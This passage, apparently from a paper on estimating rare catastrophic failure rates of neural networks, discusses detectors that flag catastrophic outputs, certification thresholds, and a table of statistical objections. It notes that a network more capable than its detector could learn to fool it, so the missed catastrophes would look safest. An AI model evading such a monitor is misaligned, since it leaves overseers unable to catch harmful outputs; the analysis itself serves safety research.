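Investigators can correct the detector's false alarms by checking the flagged outputs, about one in a thousand of which will be catastrophic. This is tedious but possible. They can't correct its misses in the same way, because the one catastrophic output it missed is among some 999 million unflagged outputs, and nobody will check those. The Center acknowledges that a network more capable than its detector could learn to fool the detector. The detector would then miss more than one in a thousand catastrophic outputs,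 and the ones it missed would be the outputs that looked safest.

Certifying a network by its estimated failure rate can hide evidence in the same way. If a new argument raises the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the network is still very unlikely to fail on any given input and would still meet a certification threshold of one in 100,000. Yet the argument is strong evidence against the network, since it raises the estimate a thousandfold and suggests that the original analysis missed something important.

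| Objection | Does it apply to estimates of networks? | How far checking helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of reference class | Hardly for stipulated inputs, fully for future use | Far, if we can generate the right inputs |
| Conflicting statistics | Yes, when arguments give different estimates | Far for common quantities, little for rare ones |
| Conditionalization | In changed form: nobody should be able to foresee the next revision | Far, where exact answers exist |
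| Hidden prior | Strongly, because training selects the weights | Far for common events, little for rare ones |
| Proportions of possible worlds | No, as regards the quantity being estimated | Not needed |
| Levi on acceptance | Only when someone certifies the network | Little, since certificates mostly concern rare failures |
| Many small risks | Yes, to beliefs that we combine freely, but not to a linear estimator | Little, if the separate risks are too rare to sample |
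| Fitelson on support | Yes, to detectors of rare misbehavior | Far for false alarms, little for missed catastrophes |
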